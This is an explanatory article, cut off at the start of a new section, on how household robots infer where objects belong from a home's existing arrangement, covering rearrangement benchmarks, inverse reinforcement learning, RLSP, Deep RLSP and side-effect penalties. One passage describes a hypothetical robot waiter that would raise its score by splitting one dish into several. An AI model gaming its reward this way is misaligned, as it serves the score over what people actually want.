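# How household robots learn where things belong from the way a home is already arranged

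## The tidying problem and how it is stated

A household robot that tidies up has to decide where each object belongs, and the right place differs from home to home. Suppose the robot is in a stocked kitchen, holding a newly bought jar of tahini. It has no record of the jar, and nobody has said where jars go. A human guest would look around, see that the peanut butter and honey are next to the bread and the pickles are in the fridge door, and make a decent guess. Researchers in robotics and machine learning are trying to give robots the same ability to infer where an object belongs from how the household has arranged its other things.

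The physical side of housework is a separate problem, and robots are getting better at it quickly. In September 2026 the company Figure AI reported a trial of its humanoid robots in 30 homes around San Francisco that were not used in their training. The robots completed 237 of 420 attempts at three chores, according to Bernard (2026), in *Ce robot a fait le ménage dans des dizaines de maison*. One chore was to gather scattered toys into a basket. The task specified the basket, so the robots did not have to work out where a family keeps its toys.

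### A goal given in advance

Roboticists use the term rearrangement for the general task of moving objects from their current arrangement into a desired one. *Rearrangement* (Batra, Chang and colleagues, 2020) gives the standard statement of the task and proposes it as a common test for embodied AI, meaning AI systems that act through a physical or simulated body. In this definition, the room starts in one state, and the robot receives a goal specification that describes a set of acceptable goal states. The robot must bring the room into any one of these states using only what its sensors pick up. The definition allows many acceptable states because objects differ in how precisely they must be placed. For example, a book can lie anywhere on a table, but a flower has to go into a narrow vase.

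Batra and colleagues list five ways to specify the goal to a robot. A designer can give coordinates for each object, show a picture of the finished room, describe it in words, or write logical conditions such as "plate 1 is on table 1". The designer can also let the robot explore the finished room and later ask it to "make it like it was before". Pictures and words leave parts of the goal unspecified, since a photograph does not show what is inside a closed cupboard and "to the right of the sofa" fits many positions.

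That last option comes closest to life in a home, and it would work well after a messy evening in the kitchen. It does not help with the tahini, because no earlier state of the kitchen contains the jar. To place it, the robot needs whatever pattern lay behind the earlier state.

Under their scoring rule, a robot's score is the percentage of tests it passes on the objects of interest, but only if it also passes a "do no harm" test on the rest of the scene. A robot that finds the right shelf for the jar but knocks over the spice rack on the way can score zero. A change that the robot causes but its task does not call for is a side effect. The designer of an experiment decides in advance which other objects must stay put, but nobody does this in a home.

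### A goal the robot has to infer

In the personalised version of the problem, the goal is the arrangement the household itself would have made, which no one describes to the robot. *Personalized Robotic Object Rearrangement from Scene Context* (Ramachandruni and Chernova, 2025) presents a notation for this problem and PARSEC, a benchmark of arrangements made by real users. The notation represents a room as objects and surfaces. A surface is any place that can hold an object, such as a shelf, drawer, hook or basket.

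| Symbol | Meaning | In the tahini kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| $S$ | The surfaces | Top shelf, bottom-left shelf, fridge door, worktop |
| $A = \{(x, s)\}$ | An arrangement: a list of which object $x$ is on or in which surface $s$ at one moment | (bread, bottom-left shelf), (pickles, fridge door) |
| $A_O^1, \dots, A_O^N$ | Past arrangements: $N$ earlier observations of how the same household placed objects | The kitchen after each of the last five shopping trips |
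| $A_P$ | The current arrangement: what is already in place when the robot starts work | The kitchen as it stands today |
| $X_U$ | The objects still to be placed | The tahini |
| $A_G$ | The arrangement that the robot produces | Today's kitchen with the tahini put away |
| $A_G^*$ | The arrangement that the user would have made | The same, with the jar where its owner wants it |

The robot must put the objects in $X_U$ on surfaces in $S$ so that $A_P$ becomes an $A_G$ as close as possible to $A_G^*$, which it never sees. It has the past arrangements, which researchers call prior scene context, and the current arrangement, which they call current scene context. Either may be missing, since the cupboards are empty on moving day and there may be no history on the robot's first day.

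A list of object-location pairs leaves out much of the detail of an arrangement. It records that the honey is on the bottom-left shelf, but not that it stands at the front with its label facing out. However, Ramachandruni and Chernova point out that methods using such lists handle unfamiliar objects better than methods that predict exact positions from images. Losing that detail is probably worth it when the robot has to put away a new jar.

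Even in this simplified problem, ten objects can be arranged on twelve surfaces in 12^10 ways, or about 62 billion. But the main difficulty, according to Collin and Ayub (2026) in *Abstention-Aware Personalized Object Rearrangement via Uncertainty-Guided LLM Assistance*, is that the right arrangement depends on the user. One person keeps everything in her kitchen in view because she forgets what she cannot see, while another displays the things he loves and hides the rest. Both kitchens are in order, but a robot that had learned one arrangement would put things in the wrong places in the other kitchen.

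People are also inconsistent in where they put things. Ramachandruni and Chernova describe a user who has put the peanut butter on different surfaces on different occasions. This user has a flexible preference, meaning that several places are acceptable for the same object. The robot can use past arrangements to narrow the options to a few shelves, then use the current arrangement to choose among them. Here, the bread is on the bottom-left shelf and the user wants sandwich ingredients and snacks together, so the peanut butter belongs there this time.

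### Preference, norm, common sense and instruction

Several different things can put a jar on a shelf, and a robot that confuses them will generalise badly.

A preference is what one person wants about where things go. *Explaining Why Things Go Where They Go* (Fashae, Burke and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of one person who wants mugs by the kettle and another who wants them in a cabinet. A household norm is a rule about objects and places that the members of a home share, usually without stating it. In a shared flat, for example, each tenant may have a shelf in the fridge, and nobody puts milk on someone else's. Collin and Ayub note that such rules are unwritten and develop over time, sometimes out of conflict, so a newcomer cannot look them up.

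A commonsense prior is an expectation, drawn from many homes or from text, that the robot has about where objects go before it looks at this home. One example is that cleaning chemicals are kept away from food. An instruction is an explicit statement from someone in the home, such as "Put the tahini in the fridge door."

These distinctions matter because the same placement can have any of these origins. The commonsense prior predicts milk in the fridge for nearly every kitchen, so the robot learns almost nothing about this household by finding it there. Flour in the fridge is much more informative, if someone put it there on purpose. People also follow norms they may not like. A tenant who would prefer the top shelf still uses the middle one if that is the norm. A robot that takes the middle shelf to be the tenant's personal preference is wrong, and the mistake will show when the tenant moves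 out and lives alone.

### Reward functions and inverse reinforcement learning

To tidy a home, a robot needs a way to compare arrangements. One way is to use a reward function, a rule that scores states of the world by how much someone wants them. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns to act in ways that earn the highest total score it can.

Fashae and colleagues offer a readable example. They score an arrangement $X$ on four considerations and add up the results:

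$$R(X; w) = w_1 f_1(X) + w_2 f_2(X) + w_3 f_3(X) + w_4 f_4(X)$$

The four functions measure how well items fit the physical space, how easy it is to reach frequently used items, whether related items sit together, and whether things are where most people would expect them. Each function gives a number between 0 and 1. Households differ in their weights $w$, which express how much the user cares about each consideration.

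Suppose a mug that its owner uses every day could go on the worktop by the kettle or in a high cabinet. The formula for convenience scores a place highest when its accessibility matches the object's frequency of use, which is 1 for this mug. With invented accessibilities of 0.9 for the worktop and 0.4 for the cabinet, convenience is 1 − (1 − 0.9)² = 0.99 on the worktop and 1 − (1 − 0.4)² = 0.64 in the cabinet. Suppose also that the commonsense scores are 0.6 for the worktop and 0.9 for the cabinet, and that the other two considerations make no difference. For someone who weights convenience at 0.8 and common sense at 0.2, the reward is 0.91 for the worktop and 0.69 for the cabinet. For someone with the opposite weights, it is 0.68 for the worktop and 0.85 for the cabinet, so the best place for the same mug in the same kitchen depends on the person's preferences.

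Fashae and colleagues used a questionnaire to measure how much each consideration matters to people. Inverse reinforcement learning instead infers the reward function from behaviour or, in a kitchen, from the traces that behaviour leaves. Brown's university lecture slides, *Inverse RL and Reward Learning from Preferences*, distinguish inferring why a human acts from imitating what the human would do. The robot has no demonstration with the tahini jar to copy, but it can score every shelf once it has an estimate of the reward function.

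The robot finds the mug by the kettle. On the numbers above, the worktop scores higher than the cabinet only when the weight on convenience is more than six sevenths of the weight on common sense. The mug's position therefore rules out owners who favour common sense more strongly than that, but leaves a wide range of others. The positions of the toaster, the good glasses and the rarely used fish kettle each narrow that range further. A single object is almost never enough to determine the weights, and sometimes even a whole kitchen isn't.

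People also make mistakes or do not care much where things go, so the calculation has to allow for choices that were not the best. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) makes the common assumption that the probability of an action rises with the exponential of the total reward the person can expect from it. In a single choice between two places, a reward gap of 0.22, as between the worktop and the cabinet for the convenience-minded owner, gives the person only about a 55 per cent chance of choosing the better place. A gap of 3 raises that chance to about 95 per cent. Under this assumption, the robot learns much less from choices that hardly mattered to the person than from those that did.

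Inverse reinforcement learning usually starts from demonstrations, which are step-by-step recordings of what a person did. A robot that arrives in a stocked kitchen has not seen any of those steps. Shah and colleagues showed that an agent can still learn a reward function from the single state the person left behind, at least in small simulated worlds.

### Why use the arrangement at all

The household could tell the robot what it wants, but this takes effort. Hu, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *EgoAsk*, point out that users who teach a robot must set up the exchange and decide what to teach, without knowing what the robot is missing. Knowledge that feels self-evident is the easiest to leave out. Asked to "put my cup back", a robot may recognise every cup on the table and still not know which one is meant or where it belongs. In their study of 18 people tidying objects in a simulated home,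 participants found it easier to keep track of what remained to teach when the robot asked the questions, but overall workload did not differ significantly between the teaching methods. Answering questions still takes effort, whereas the household has already arranged its shelves for its own reasons, so learning from them requires no further work from anyone.

Learning from the existing arrangement can also capture preferences that people forget to specify. In *Learning preferences by looking at the world*, Shah and Krasheninnikov (2019) describe a hypothetical robot waiter that earns one point of reward for every dish it serves. It would have no reason to avoid tracking dirt across the floor or knocking over a cabinet of wine bottles in its hurry, and it could raise its score by splitting one dish into several. Such a robot ignores whatever its reward function leaves out, and people leave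 out a lot. They are most likely to forget preferences that the room already satisfies, such as clean floors, because nothing draws attention to them.

The room still carries that information. Shah and Krasheninnikov argue that if its owners hadn't cared about dirt, someone would have walked in with dirty shoes by now. More generally, Shah and colleagues claim that an environment in which people have been acting is "already optimized for what humans want". That is too strong for a real kitchen, where some things are on the worktop because somebody was tired. But the claim only has to be partly true for a robot to learn something useful from the shelves, and people who use a kitchen every day have made many small corrections to it.

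The robot with the tahini has to work out why the items already on the shelf are arranged as they are. Peanut butter might be next to bread because both are used for sandwiches, because one person habitually puts it there, or because that was the only free space. The robot also has to extend the pattern it finds to predict where a new object goes.

The robot also has to decide whether to act at all. Collin and Ayub add an "unplaced" option to the set of surfaces in their notation, so that leaving an object alone counts as an answer. They call this choice abstention. A method that learns only from the existing state can leave too much alone. Shah, in *Extracting and Using Preference Information from the State of the World*, describes a status quo bias, in which the inferred reward tends to favour the observed state strongly because it is inferred on the assumption that the person had already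 optimised that state. A robot that followed only this reward might leave the whole kitchen as it found it, including the dirty dishes.

The remaining question is what carries over to another home. "Next to the peanut butter" may still apply there, but "bottom-left shelf" will not if the new kitchen has only drawers. Batra and colleagues recommend that researchers test robots by default on objects and rooms not used in training, since a tidying robot will encounter both in each buyer's home.

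## Inferring what a person wants from one observed state

Shah and colleagues turned their claim about lived-in environments into an algorithm, Reward Learning by Simulating the Past (RLSP). An agent using RLSP observes one state of a room, works through the ways a person could have produced it, and searches for the reward function that makes that state most likely.

In the paper's main example, Alice asks her robot to go to a purple door, and the shortest path runs over a vase that she forgot to mention. A robot rewarded only for being at the door will break the vase. But Alice had been walking around the room before the robot arrived, and the vase is still whole. As with the clean floors, the best explanation is that she was taking care not to break it, since otherwise she would probably have knocked it over by now.

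The room also has carpets, but the robot learns almost nothing from them, because the room looks the same whether Alice walked on them or around them. It could learn more from a carpet that shows footprints. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) describes a goal that people can reach by a paved path or across a carpet. If the carpet has no footprints, people must have stayed off it on purpose, and the robot should stay off it too.

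Signs of effort are especially informative. AIhub's *Learning what to do by simulating the past* (2021) gives the example of a house of cards. Visitors don't need to be told not to knock it down, because someone must have gone to a lot of trouble to build it. Shah and Krasheninnikov point out that a vase gathers dust without anyone's help, so a dusty vase does not show that Alice likes dust. The robot therefore has to know what happens in a room when nobody does anything. In the tahini kitchen, someone has to put jars next to the bread, but crumbs collect under the toaster by themselves, and a robot that did not know this might try to preserve them.

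### Penalising change instead

Researchers already had another way to protect the vase: penalising the robot for changing things. According to a short review of work on side effects in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026), the designer usually picks a baseline, often what would happen if the agent did nothing, and subtracts reward for departures from it.

*Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) notes that using the state in which the robot started as the baseline can penalise the robot for changes it did not cause. An inaction baseline avoids this by using the state the room would now be in if the robot had never acted. A stepwise version compares each action with doing nothing at that moment.

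The designer must also decide how to measure a departure. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) summarises two well-known measures. Relative reachability penalises actions that make other states harder to reach. It penalises breaking the vase heavily because no later action can make the vase intact again. Attainable utility preservation penalises actions that greatly change how well the agent could pursue a set of auxiliary goals, on the theory that such actions probably also affect what people care about. The paper extends this second measure by adjusting the penalty's strength as the agent acts.

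These penalties are convenient because they don't require knowing what Alice wants, but for the same reason they block changes she would welcome. Shah and Krasheninnikov imagine a robot that is asked for coffee and buys a cup, because making one would affect the water and the coffee maker. The problem is worse for a tidying robot, whose job is to change things. A penalty on deviation treats moving a jar to the right shelf the same as moving it to the wrong one. A penalty on lost reachability is close to zero for both moves, because someone can always move the jar back. To tell the two moves apart, the robot needs some estimate of Alice's preferences.

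### The sum over possible pasts

RLSP models the room as a Markov decision process, a standard description of a world in which an agent's actions lead from one state to the next with known probabilities. Time runs from $-T$, when Alice began to act, to 0, when the robot first looks. As in the mug example, her reward in any state $s$ is a weighted sum of features:

$$r(s;\theta)=\theta^{\top} f(s)$$

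The features $f(s)$ are facts such as the number of broken vases. The designer writes them by hand, and the robot has to find the weights $\theta$.

Alice is noisily rational: she follows the exponential rule described earlier, so she takes action $a$ in state $s$ with probability

$$\pi_t(a\mid s,\theta)=\frac{\exp Q_t(s,a;\theta)}{\sum_{a'}\exp Q_t(s,a';\theta)}$$

where $Q_t$ measures how well she can expect to do by taking that action and then carrying on in the same noisy way until time 0. Jeon and colleagues derive this rule from a weaker assumption. Suppose all the robot knows is that a person's choices come, on average, within some margin of the best available. The exponential rule is then the distribution that adds the least further information.

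A complete past, or trajectory $\tau$, lists every state and action from $-T$ to 0. Its probability is the chance of the starting state, multiplied at each step by the chance of Alice's action and the chance that the world responds as it did:

$$p(\tau\mid\theta)=p(s_{-T})\prod_{t=-T}^{-1}\pi_t(a_t\mid s_t,\theta)\,\mathcal{T}(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)$$

Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning would observe $\tau$ and look for the $\theta$ that makes it most likely. The robot has only the last state, $s_0$, so it adds up the probabilities of all the pasts that end there:

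$$p(s_0\mid\theta)=\sum_{\tau\ \text{ending in}\ s_0}p(\tau\mid\theta)$$

RLSP then climbs towards the weights that make $s_0$ most likely. The direction of each step is the gradient:

$$\nabla_\theta\ln p(s_0\mid\theta)=\sum_{\tau}p(\tau\mid s_0,\theta)\,\nabla_\theta\ln p(\tau\mid\theta)$$

This is an average of the gradients that ordinary inverse reinforcement learning would compute for each past, weighted by how plausible that past is given the room as the robot found it. In a world without chance, the gradient for one past is the total of each feature along that past, minus the total that a person with weights $\theta$ would be expected to accumulate from the same starting point. If the pasts that fit the room contain fewer broken vases than expected under the current weights, the update lowers the weight on broken vases. When chance affects what happens, another term corrects for outcomes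 that Alice could not have foreseen when she acted.

Listing every possible past would be impractical, since five possible actions over twenty steps give about 95 trillion action sequences. Shah and colleagues avoid this with dynamic programming, which carries running totals forward from one time step to the next and so visits each state once per step. This works in a room with a manageable number of states, but not in a kitchen, which has far too many possible arrangements.

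They also describe a slower method that samples many candidate reward functions instead of finding a single best one. Their first trials were noisy, and they did not pursue it. The method could help a household robot, because the spread of candidates would show which of Alice's preferences are still uncertain, and therefore what to ask her about.

### Two routes past a vase

A small example shows how much a robot can infer from an intact vase. Suppose Alice can take either of two equally long routes to the door, one of which goes over the vase. Let $w$ be the strength of her aversion to breaking it, and treat each trip as a separate choice. On any one trip, she avoids the vase with probability $1/(1+e^{-w})$.

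| Alice's attitude | $w$ | Vase intact after one trip | Vase intact after five trips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants it broken | −3 | 0.05 | 0.0000002 |
| Indifferent | 0 | 0.50 | 0.03 |
| Averse to breaking it | 3 | 0.95 | 0.78 |

The intact vase favours aversion over indifference by only 1.9 to 1 after one trip, but by about 25 to 1 after five. A robot that began by considering the two equally likely would then put the chance of aversion at about 96 per cent.

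The gradient here is the expected number of times a person with weight $w$ would walk over the vase. For an indifferent Alice making five trips, that number is 2.5. The pasts that fit an intact vase contain no such walks, so the algorithm raises $w$. At $w=3$ the expected number has fallen to 0.24, but it never reaches zero. A stronger aversion always explains the intact vase slightly better, so the estimate would grow without limit unless something constrained it.

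Shah and colleagues prevent this with a Gaussian prior, a bell-shaped starting belief that makes very large weights unlikely. If the prior has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the best estimate of $w$ in this example is about 0.4 after one trip and 1.2 after five. The robot can therefore be confident that Alice cares about the vase but still have a poor idea of how much.

The full algorithm would give different numbers, because Alice plans ahead and is penalised at every step after breaking the vase, but the logic is the same. It depends on her having had a real opportunity to break the vase. If the vase were so far out of the way that even an indifferent person would avoid it on 99 trips out of 100, finding it intact after five trips would favour aversion by at most 1.05 to 1.

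### Combining the inferred reward with the instruction

Once the robot has an estimate of Alice's reward, it still has to do what she asked. Shah and colleagues simply add the two:

$$\theta_{\text{final}}=\theta_{\text{Alice}}+\lambda\,\theta_{\text{spec}}$$

Here $\theta_{\text{spec}}$ is the reward that Alice or a designer specified, and $\lambda$ sets how much it counts. The specified and inferred rewards will often conflict, because the inferred reward is biased toward the status quo and people usually give a robot instructions when they want something to change.

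A Bayesian version, which looks more principled, takes the specified reward as the robot's starting belief about what Alice wants and updates that belief on the state of the room. This assumes that her instruction resembles her overall preferences, but the instruction predictably leaves out preferences that the room already satisfies. In the experiments, the Bayesian version and simple addition performed about equally well, with slight evidence that addition was more robust. Addition also works when the specified and inferred rewards use different features.

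Shah and colleagues suggest splitting the inferred reward into the task Alice was pursuing and the conditions she wanted to preserve while pursuing it. The robot would keep only the conditions. It should avoid the vase as Alice did, but it shouldn't walk to the black door just because she used to. As future work, Shah and Krasheninnikov propose finding the split by observing several people who have different tasks but share conditions. In a home, those shared conditions would closely resemble household norms.

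### Tests in small simulated rooms

The status quo bias also makes an inferred reward hard to test on its own, since the robot may stay put. Shah and colleagues therefore gave the robot an instruction that left out part of what Alice wanted, and checked whether RLSP could infer the rest. They built five gridworlds, simulated rooms divided into squares, and compared four robots. The first followed only the specified reward. The second added a penalty for any deviation from the features of the starting state, and the third added one for reducing relative reachability. The fourth used RLSP. In the main tests, they gave RLSP Alice's starting point.

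| Robot | Vase | Toy train | Apples | Batteries, full instruction | Batteries, partial instruction | Far-away vase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specified reward only | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds | Fails | Fails |
| Deviation penalty | Succeeds | Fails | Fails | Only with a small penalty | Fails | Succeeds |
| Relative reachability | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails | Only with a small penalty | Fails | Succeeds |
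| RLSP | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails |

All three more careful robots went around the vase. In the second room, a toy train ran along a track and would break if the robot stepped on it. The robot with the deviation penalty immediately broke the train, because the penalty covered changes in the train's position and a broken train stays where it is. The robot using relative reachability avoided this because breaking the train is irreversible. RLSP gave the train's position no weight, because it did not help explain the state of the room, and gave broken trains a negative weight.

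The apple room contained some trees and a basket with two apples, and the robot had no instruction. Neither penalty gives a robot a reason to pick apples. RLSP inferred that Alice had put the apples in the basket and wanted more there, so the robot harvested the rest.

In the battery room, the train stops after ten time steps unless someone puts in a new battery. Alice had already used one of her two. The penalties counted using the other as damage, so the robots with those penalties let the train stop when the instruction mentioned only the purple door. The RLSP robot delivered the battery, but it also inferred that Alice disliked batteries, because wanting to get rid of batteries and wanting to keep the train running explain the room almost equally well. In the apple room, it likewise assigned a small reward to carrying apples. The robot behaved correctly in both rooms, but part of its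 reason was wrong, which could lead to mistakes elsewhere. If the train were gone, for example, it might throw away the spare batteries.

Shah and colleagues doubt that a robot should take up tasks it has inferred, because it may pursue one of them instead of the task Alice set. Their tests are also limited as evidence, because each room was designed to display one property of the algorithm and the researchers tuned the balance between the specified reward and the other terms for every method. A robot in a home gets no such tuning and does not know whether its instruction has left something out.

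### The far-away vase and the wrong time span

RLSP failed in the fifth room, where the vase stood directly on the robot's route but far from any sensible route between Alice's starting point and her goal. Alice would probably not have broken the vase whether or not she cared about it, so RLSP gave broken vases a weight near zero. The robot walked straight into the vase and broke it, whereas both penalties prevented this.

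Shah and colleagues fixed this by no longer telling the robot where Alice had started. They instead gave it a uniform prior, which treats every possible starting state as equally likely. The simulated pasts now included some in which Alice began at the purple door and would have had to pass the vase, so the intact vase became evidence of her preferences again, and the robot went around it. With the same uncertainty in the original vase room, the robot inferred a weaker aversion to breakage but no longer inferred a spurious liking for carpets.

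The first result may not have been a failure. *Learning What to Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) later described the same room as a test of what an algorithm should not be able to learn, because a vase that Alice never went near is very little evidence of what she wants. That is right about the evidence. If Alice started in the far corner, the uniform prior protects the vase by giving weight to trips she never made. But breaking the vase would still be a bad outcome, and a lack of evidence that she cares about it is a poor reason to break it. A household robot should keep some general penalty on irreversible damage to objects when the state of the home gives no evidence about them.

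RLSP also has to assume how long Alice has been acting. When the assumed time $T$ was too short, performance fell, because someone who has taken only one or two steps could have been heading almost anywhere. When $T$ was too long, the robot became more confident about what to avoid, because a vase that stays intact for longer is stronger evidence that Alice was careful around it. But the robot became worse at inferring what to do, because two apples in a basket after 100 time steps suggest someone who doesn't much want apples. In the battery room, a long $T$ implied that Alice had waited until the 98th step to replace the battery, which fits hardly any reward function.

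Even then, the robot did no worse than if it had followed the specified reward alone. That is reassuring for small rooms, though Shah and colleagues warn that it may not hold where people make long plans and the robot sees only part of them. A real kitchen also has no single $T$, since the spice rack may have taken ten years to reach its present order while the lentils on the worktop arrived an hour ago.

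### Deep RLSP

The original algorithm needs a complete list of states, hand-written features, and exact knowledge of how the world works. Lindner and colleagues developed a version called Deep RLSP that doesn't need the list or the hand-written features, but still uses a simulator to supply the knowledge of how the world works.

Deep RLSP learns its features with a variational autoencoder, a neural network that compresses each state into a short list of numbers and learns to rebuild the state from that list. For most tasks, the training data came from simulated bodies moving at random. The reward is still a weighted sum of features, and Deep RLSP infers only the weights from the observed state, because a single state contains too little information to determine both the features and the weights. If a network learned both from that state, it could assign a reward of 1 to that exact state and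 0 to every other. This would fit the evidence perfectly but give a robot no basis for choosing among the other states.

The other new idea is to sample possible pasts by working backwards from the observed state, using two more learned models. The inverse policy predicts which action led to a given state, and the inverse dynamics model uses that state and action to predict the state before. Alternating between them produces a past that always ends in the observed state.

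Each update then has three steps. The algorithm simulates backwards from $s_0$ for $T$ steps and adds up the features along the way. From the earliest states it reaches, it simulates forwards, using a policy trained on the current estimate of the reward, and adds up the features again. Finally it subtracts the second total from the first:

$$\nabla_\theta\ln p(s_0\mid\theta)\approx\mathbb{E}_{\text{backward}}\Big[\sum_{t=-T}^{0}\phi(s_t)\Big]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{forward}}\Big[\sum_{t=-T}^{0}\phi(s'_t)\Big]$$

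Here $\phi$ stands for the learned features. Suppose the robot sees an intact vase but currently estimates that Alice wants it broken. The backward simulations contain an intact vase throughout, because they all have to end with one. The forward simulations don't have to end that way, so the simulated Alice breaks the vase. This difference lowers the reward for broken vases, and the updates stop when the two kinds of simulation match.

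In practice the backward models were hard to train, and their errors grew with every step. Lindner and colleagues began with simulations of one step ($T=1$) and gradually lengthened them to ten. When they tried thirty, the results got worse.

Deep RLSP behaved as RLSP had in all the gridworlds when given the original hand-written features. The harder tests used three bodies in MuJoCo, a physics simulator: a pendulum to balance upright, a two-legged "cheetah" and a one-legged hopper. For each task, the researchers trained a policy on the true reward, took 1, 10 or 50 snapshots of it in action, and gave the algorithm only those snapshots, which included each joint's position and speed.

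They compared Deep RLSP with AverageFeatures, which skips the simulated past and rewards the agent for staying similar to the observed state. They also ran GAIL, an established imitation method, and gave it the action and the following state along with each snapshot. Higher scores are better. In each pair, the first number is the average score with one snapshot and the second is the average with 50.

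| Task | Policy trained on the true reward | Deep RLSP | AverageFeatures | GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balance the pendulum | 1,000 | 303 / 339 | 6 / 6 | 1,000 / 1,000 |
| Cheetah running forward | 13,236 | 4,591 / 6,078 | 6,466 / 4,504 | −288 / −54 |
| Cheetah running backward | 13,361 | 5,730 / 7,588 | 12,443 / 11,616 | −335 / 2,113 |
| Hopper, trial ends at a fall | 3,274 | 68 / 72 | 99 / 65 | 991 / 501 |
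| Hopper, falls cost points | 3,363 | 1,850 / 1,667 | 2,537 / 2,078 | 990 / 508 |

The simple baseline does surprisingly well on the cheetah running backward. From one snapshot it scored 12,443, which is 93 per cent of the score of the policy trained on the true reward, while Deep RLSP scored 5,730. The snapshot includes the cheetah's speed and direction, so an agent that tries to stay in that state will run. On the pendulum, the baseline scored 6 and Deep RLSP scored 303, but the Deep RLSP figure is unreliable because it averages three runs with a standard error of 299, about what one good run and two failures would produce.

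The hopper scores depend heavily on the rule that a fall ends the trial. Deep RLSP learned to hop but often fell over. GAIL's hopper stood still or toppled slowly, so it lasted longer and scored higher.

Simulating the past was more useful for unusual skills. From a single snapshot of the cheetah balancing on its front leg, Deep RLSP learned to balance and move slowly forward, though it sometimes fell. AverageFeatures produced nothing like it. A leap was harder because one image of a body in mid-air does not show how it took off, and Deep RLSP needed 50 snapshots to match the original closely. The researchers judged these results by watching videos. They also found that a new policy trained hard on the learned reward behaved worse than the one Deep RLSP had learned while inferring that reward. In the balancing task, for example, the newly trained cheetah tended to fall or do forward flips.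 This suggests that such a reward is better used as a rough guide than maximised.

The baseline's success suggests that, for many objects, a tidying robot could probably just keep shelves as they are, if people already have them as they like. But preserving the observed state can fail, as it did in the battery room gridworld, where AverageFeatures inferred that nobody should use up batteries. A kitchen robot using the same method would try to keep a half-full coffee tin half full, whereas one that considered how the tin came to be half full might infer that someone drinks coffee.

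Both methods still assume that one person produced the state and was free to improve it. Lindner and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption fails in shared homes and in rooms that are messy because their owner is too busy to clean them.

### The state as a choice

Jeon and colleagues offer another way to interpret the same evidence. They treat many kinds of human behaviour as a choice from a set of options, made more or less in line with the person's reward. When someone corrects a robot's arm, the options are all the corrections they could have made. When someone switches a robot off, the alternative was to leave it on. The current state of a room is also treated as a choice among all the states the room could have been in. Shoes neatly aligned at the entrance could have been lying anywhere, but someone took the trouble to arrange them.

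Their formula for the probability of a state $s^*$ is

$$P(s^*\mid r)=\frac{\exp\big(\beta\,\bar r(s^*)\big)}{\sum_{s}\exp\big(\beta\,\bar r(s)\big)}$$

where $\bar r(s)$ is the average reward over all the pasts that end in $s$, each counted equally, and $\beta$ measures how reliably the person picks the better option. This looks close to RLSP, but it averages the rewards of the pasts before taking the exponential, while RLSP adds up the probabilities of the pasts themselves.

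The order of these steps can reverse the answer. Suppose two pasts lead to a tidy shelf, a direct one with a total reward of 0 and a very roundabout one with a reward of −4. A single past with a reward of −1 leads to an untidy shelf. If these are the only pasts, chance plays no part and $\beta$ is 1, RLSP gives the tidy shelf a probability of 73 per cent, because the direct past is likely and the roundabout one adds almost nothing. In the formula above, the roundabout past lowers the tidy shelf's average reward to −2, and its probability falls to 27 per cent. RLSP is a more convincing account of how a room came to look as it does, since people seldom take very roundabout routes.

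The choice reading is more useful when the robot has other evidence as well. Each kind of behaviour gives a probability of the same form, so the robot can multiply them together:

$$P(c_1,\dots,c_n\mid r)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}P(c_i\mid r)$$

The observed kitchen might be $c_1$, and $c_2$ might be the owner taking the tahini from the robot and putting it on another shelf. The multiplication is valid only if the pieces of evidence are independent given the reward.

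Jeon and colleagues also warn that a robot may get implicit options wrong because it does not observe them. For example, it might assume that the owner of the pickles chose the fridge door over every other surface in the kitchen. If only the door had room for the jar, the owner had no choice, and the robot can't learn a preference from where the jar was put.

### Successors since 2022

No known successor to RLSP from 2022 to 2026 has been used in a real home. The closest related work comes from cognitive science. *Inferring the Future by Imagining the Past* (Chandra, Chen and colleagues, 2023) models how people infer from a still scene what someone is trying to do.

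Like Deep RLSP, Chandra and colleagues' algorithm samples possible pasts backwards from the observed state. It borrows its sampling techniques from computer graphics, where rendering programs trace rays of light from the camera back to the lamp because most rays that leave the lamp never reach the camera. An earlier method simulated people forwards and discarded every path that missed the observed state. In a grid of 49 squares, that method needed more than 300,000 samples per goal, while Chandra and colleagues reached comparable results with ten.

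They also dropped two assumptions that make RLSP awkward in a home. Their method considers pasts of every length, so it needs no fixed $T$. It also doesn't assume that the person had finished, whereas RLSP treats the observed state as the end of Alice's efforts. A robot using RLSP that was switched on while Alice was halfway through making dinner would mistake the chopped onions on the worktop for a finished arrangement.

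One of their tests is fairly close to inferring what someone wants from how a shelf is arranged. A fire alarm interrupts a person who is stacking letter blocks to spell a word, and the algorithm infers from the blocks left on the table which word they intended and which blocks they had touched. Across this and the other tasks, its answers agreed well with those of 200 human participants. But the method assumes that the person is pursuing a single goal from a list short enough to check item by item, and a household's preferences about where things go meet neither condition.

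Other recent work adds evidence to the observed state. *Time-Reversed Imaging* (2026) argues that a single ordinary photograph is compatible with an unlimited number of past events. It narrows them down with heat and ultraviolet traces, which show what someone has recently touched or sat on. A robot could use such traces to identify which jar a person had just handled. However, the traces fade, and they show what happened but not why. *Inferring the Unspoken* (2025) returns to watching people, using a model to infer the relevant preference from a user's earlier behaviour and the current scene.

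In *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026) let a person correct a robot by editing the scene. The robot repeats the same motion while the person moves objects until the motion becomes acceptable. Since nothing else has changed, the objects the person moved must explain the difference. In one test, the robot had to learn to stay away from a laptop that stood beside a harmless cup. None of the models identified which object mattered from corrections to the robot's arm, but one learned a preference close to the true one when the laptop was moved instead. The researchers made all the edits themselves in extended reality, a virtual or augmented scene, and have yet to run a user study. A robot in a stocked kitchen has a harder problem, because it sees the combined result of years of such edits and has no record of which object anyone moved,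 or when.

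## Telling deliberate placement from mess, habit and compromise

RLSP assumes that one person arranged the room, trying to get it the way they wanted. A real kitchen at the end of the day is harder to interpret. A cereal box on the worktop may be kept there, but someone may also have left it out after breakfast, or a visiting child may have put it there because he couldn't reach the cupboard.

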